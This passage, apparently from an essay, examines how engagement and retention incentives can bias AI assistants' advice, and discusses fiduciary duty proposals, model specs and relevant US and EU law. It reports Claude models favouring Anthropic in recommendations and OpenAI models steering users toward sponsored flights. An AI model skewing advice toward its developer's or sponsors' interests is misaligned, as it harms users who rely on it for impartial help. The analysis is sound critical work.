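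Lange proposes a second barrier, inside the company. One team would be accountable for engagement and retention, and another would control training, evaluation and other choices that affect users. Independent reviewers would check the second team's work against users' interests, and the company would record the reasons for each decision. The people choosing the budgeting assistant's next version would then never see how many subscribers each candidate had kept.

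Without retention figures, the second team would need something else to choose by. Lange acknowledges that separation is harder for AI than for a financial adviser, whose commission is distinct from the advice. In a commercial assistant, the engagement measure is closely tied to what the training optimises, and the two are hard to separate with current methods. A company could keep its retention figures from the second team and still train on thumbs-up ratings that happened to predict retention, as Meta's "Love" reactions did.

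### Choosing a better target

After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it was working on better measures of whether ChatGPT helps people in the long run, so that it would rely less on their immediate reactions. It also added reminders to take a break during long sessions. A longer trial can change which version of a product performs better. Facebook's data scientists reported in *Notifications: why less is more* (2022) that when they sent people fewer notifications, visits fell at first, but the loss reversed over about a year. But they still measured success by use of the app, so a longer trial of this kind corrects a bias only if it eventually drives people away.

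Another option is to ask users to judge the advice once they have had time to see how it turned out. This should work for a hotel. It works less well for the budgeting app, because people who stay can't see how they would have done if they had left. A survey inside the app would also miss everyone who had cancelled. People's considered preferences can also be flawed. For example, selecting posts by Twitter users' stated preferences removed posts from their political opponents.

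Even an imperfect second measure can offset some of the drift that retention causes. The budgeting company could pay independent advisers to work out g for a few hundred users each month, and reject any version that gave those users worse advice than the last one. The sample could be much smaller than the one needed to measure retention, which would limit the cost. If g were accurate, a sample of 400 users would reveal about 50 wrong answers from an assistant with a λ of 0.25.

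### Published rules and measured behaviour

Developers also write documents describing how they want their models to behave, and use them in training. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI described parts of it as public commitments about what it trains for, beyond any behaviour that outsiders can measure directly. In a section headed "No other objectives", the company committed to aim for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

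OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on October 29, 2026, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. Faithfulness, the foundational value, covers the intentions of users, developers and OpenAI, so it does not by itself settle what a model should do when the user's interests conflict with the company's.

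In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, and not to encourage reliance that the user would reject on reflection. It also wants Claude to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when informing or advising people, except where Claude's own behaviour could cause the company legal, financial or reputational harm.

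OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows for a similar exception by listing protection of the company from such harm among its goals. These exceptions are understandable, since a model that defames people can bankrupt its developer. But Chen and colleagues suspect that fear of legal trouble tilted the Chinese hospital chatbot towards tests and away from drugs. A model could follow these rules and still give advice that protects its developer at the user's expense.

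Finding out whether a model follows its developer's rules requires measuring its behaviour. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, reports that OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the October Spec, and that it is exploring new training methods to help them absorb the Spec's principles.

Anthropic's rule on favouritism is specific enough to test. Two results suggest, at least on the surface, that its models don't follow the rule: they recommended Claude far more often than other companies' models did, and Claude gave lower odds of an AI crash to a user thinking of investing in Anthropic. Neither result shows a commercial motive, but the rule is about how much weight the models give Anthropic's interests, and users would get the same advice whatever the motive. A fair test of the constitution would compare models that Anthropic trained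 before and after adopting it. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for either company's rules.

A rule can also have the opposite of its intended effect. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's best interests, two of OpenAI's models generally recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often. The instruction was in a prompt and was not a principle used in training, but the result is a good reason not to assume a rule will work as intended.

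### A duty that a company can breach without doing harm

Trustees, lawyers and doctors owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to put the client's interests first. In August 2026, Lange argued that companies offering AI assistants over long periods owe their users the same duty. On this account, a fiduciary relationship arises when one party undertakes to act in another's interest and the other reasonably relies on it. Companies rarely say in words that they undertake this, and may deny it in their terms of service, but Lange argues that they do so through design, by building an assistant that seems attentive, constant and concerned for the user. The duty falls on whoever controls the training and other choices that affect users, but it does not necessarily extend to open models that people run themselves.

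The duty of loyalty forbids a company from letting its interest in engagement shape the assistant at the user's expense. Lange holds that a conflict of interest breaches this duty whether or not it causes harm. A trustee who invests a client's money in the trustee's own business breaches the duty even if the business does well, because the client was entitled to a judgment free of the trustee's own interest.

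This would make the budgeting company much easier to hold to account. An investigator would only have to show that the company had let subscription revenue influence its choice of assistant, which its own records could establish. The investigator would not need to estimate λ or work out what each user gained by leaving.

The strictness is also the main reason to resist the argument. If retention tracks usefulness, as OpenAI maintains, a company that optimises for retention could breach its duty while giving excellent advice. Lange replies that loyalty allows companies to make a profit and consider commercial factors, but not to trade users' interests for their own. On this view, optimising for a measure of user benefit creates no conflict. That answer is persuasive for companies that have such a measure, but most of the difficulty comes from companies that don't.

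Lange borrows a sequence of steps for handling conflicts of interest from fiduciary law. The company must eliminate the conflict if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, so that it no longer affects the company's judgment, and if that fails, it must stop the conflicted activity. The budgeting company could eliminate its conflict by charging a single upfront fee. It could try to neutralise it by training the assistant to advise on cancelling without any data on which users stayed. If neither works, the assistant should decline to advise on cancelling and refer the user to someone independent.

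Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, similarly proposes that designers treat chatbots as "digital fiduciaries". A chatbot with a conflict of interest would have to disclose it, eliminate it or refuse to answer. If its operator had taken money from payday lenders, it would have to mention this when a small business asked about loans. If a user asked Grok about Elon Musk, it could point out that Musk's ownership makes it unlikely to be neutral. The test for disclosure would be whether a reasonable person would consider the chatbot compromised.

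Erickson answers three objections:

- A tool cannot owe anyone loyalty. Erickson replies that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy the chatbot, and that a hammer does not present itself as an adviser.
- The standard may be impractical or hold back the technology. Law firms and doctors could have made the same complaint, and they manage to work under such duties.
- A loyal chatbot might overrule its users for their own good. Erickson thinks it could refuse the most serious requests but should still answer questions about, for example, vaping, with a warning about the risks.

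The reply about practicality is the least convincing one when the bias is learned, because a lawyer usually knows who is paying, but the budgeting assistant may have no representation of its operator's revenue to disclose. Erickson's proposal also accepts disclosure as one way to deal with a conflict of interest, and the coin-jar experiment shows that disclosure can fail badly.

### Khan and Pozen's criticism

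In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that technology companies holding large amounts of personal data should owe their users duties of loyalty as "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen criticised the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019).

Khan and Pozen's first objection to a duty of loyalty to users is that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe a fiduciary duty to its shareholders. If the company earns its money by holding users' attention and selling advertising, loyalty to users would require it to act against its own business model. Khan and Pozen doubt that a court would enforce the duty that far, and expect it would eventually forbid only flagrant abuses. They also reject the comparison with doctors, whose income does not ordinarily depend on making patients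 more vulnerable. Their last objection, a political one, is that a reassuring label might take the place of stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies or banning some business models outright.

Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders just as any other regulation does. He also saw no reason why governments could not both impose the duty and enforce competition law. Lange tries to avoid the objections by limiting the proposal to long-term relationships with AI assistants, prescribing changes inside companies, and offering the duty as an addition to other regulation.

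Balkin's reply addresses the formal conflict between shareholders and users, but not how strictly courts would apply the duty. Lange's argument makes that question more pressing. If companies cannot yet separate engagement from what they optimise, the third step in the sequence applies and they must stop. Enforcing that step would mean banning assistants trained on retention, which is close to the kind of structural measure Khan and Pozen wanted, and courts that shied away from doing so would confirm their prediction.

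### The law as it stands

In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that brokers and investment advisers using predictive technology to interact with investors should have to eliminate or neutralise any conflict that put the firm's interests first, not just disclose it. Firms objected that the proposal defined the technology so broadly that it could cover ordinary spreadsheets, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025. Investment advisers still owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation. Those duties apply to firms that use a chatbot, but a general-purpose assistant that discusses pensions is not obviously an adviser or a broker.

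The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest platforms must also offer a version that does not rely on profiling. The Act also prohibits platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The drafters had feeds and marketplaces in mind, so it is less clear how the rules on recommendations apply to a chatbot that writes a single answer.

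The EU's AI Act has a more general ban, in force since February 2025, on AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban applies whether the distortion is the aim or only the effect, which makes it easier to apply to unintended bias. But a bias that costs users a few dollars a month would probably fall short of significant harm, and it may be hard to call a slightly high threshold for recommending cancellation a manipulative technique.

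In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, and the agency does not have to prove intent. This gives some legal weight to the promise in OpenAI's advertising principles that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, because the promise would be misleading if ads did influence them.

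A company that has promised nothing about its advice is harder to pursue this way, though the FTC could still argue that the practice is unfair. The agency would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss to many people can count as substantial. The budgeting assistant costs the average user who asks about cancelling only 31 cents a month, but if a million people asked, together they would lose more than $300,000 a month. To prove that loss, the agency would need to know how much each of them stood to gain by leaving.
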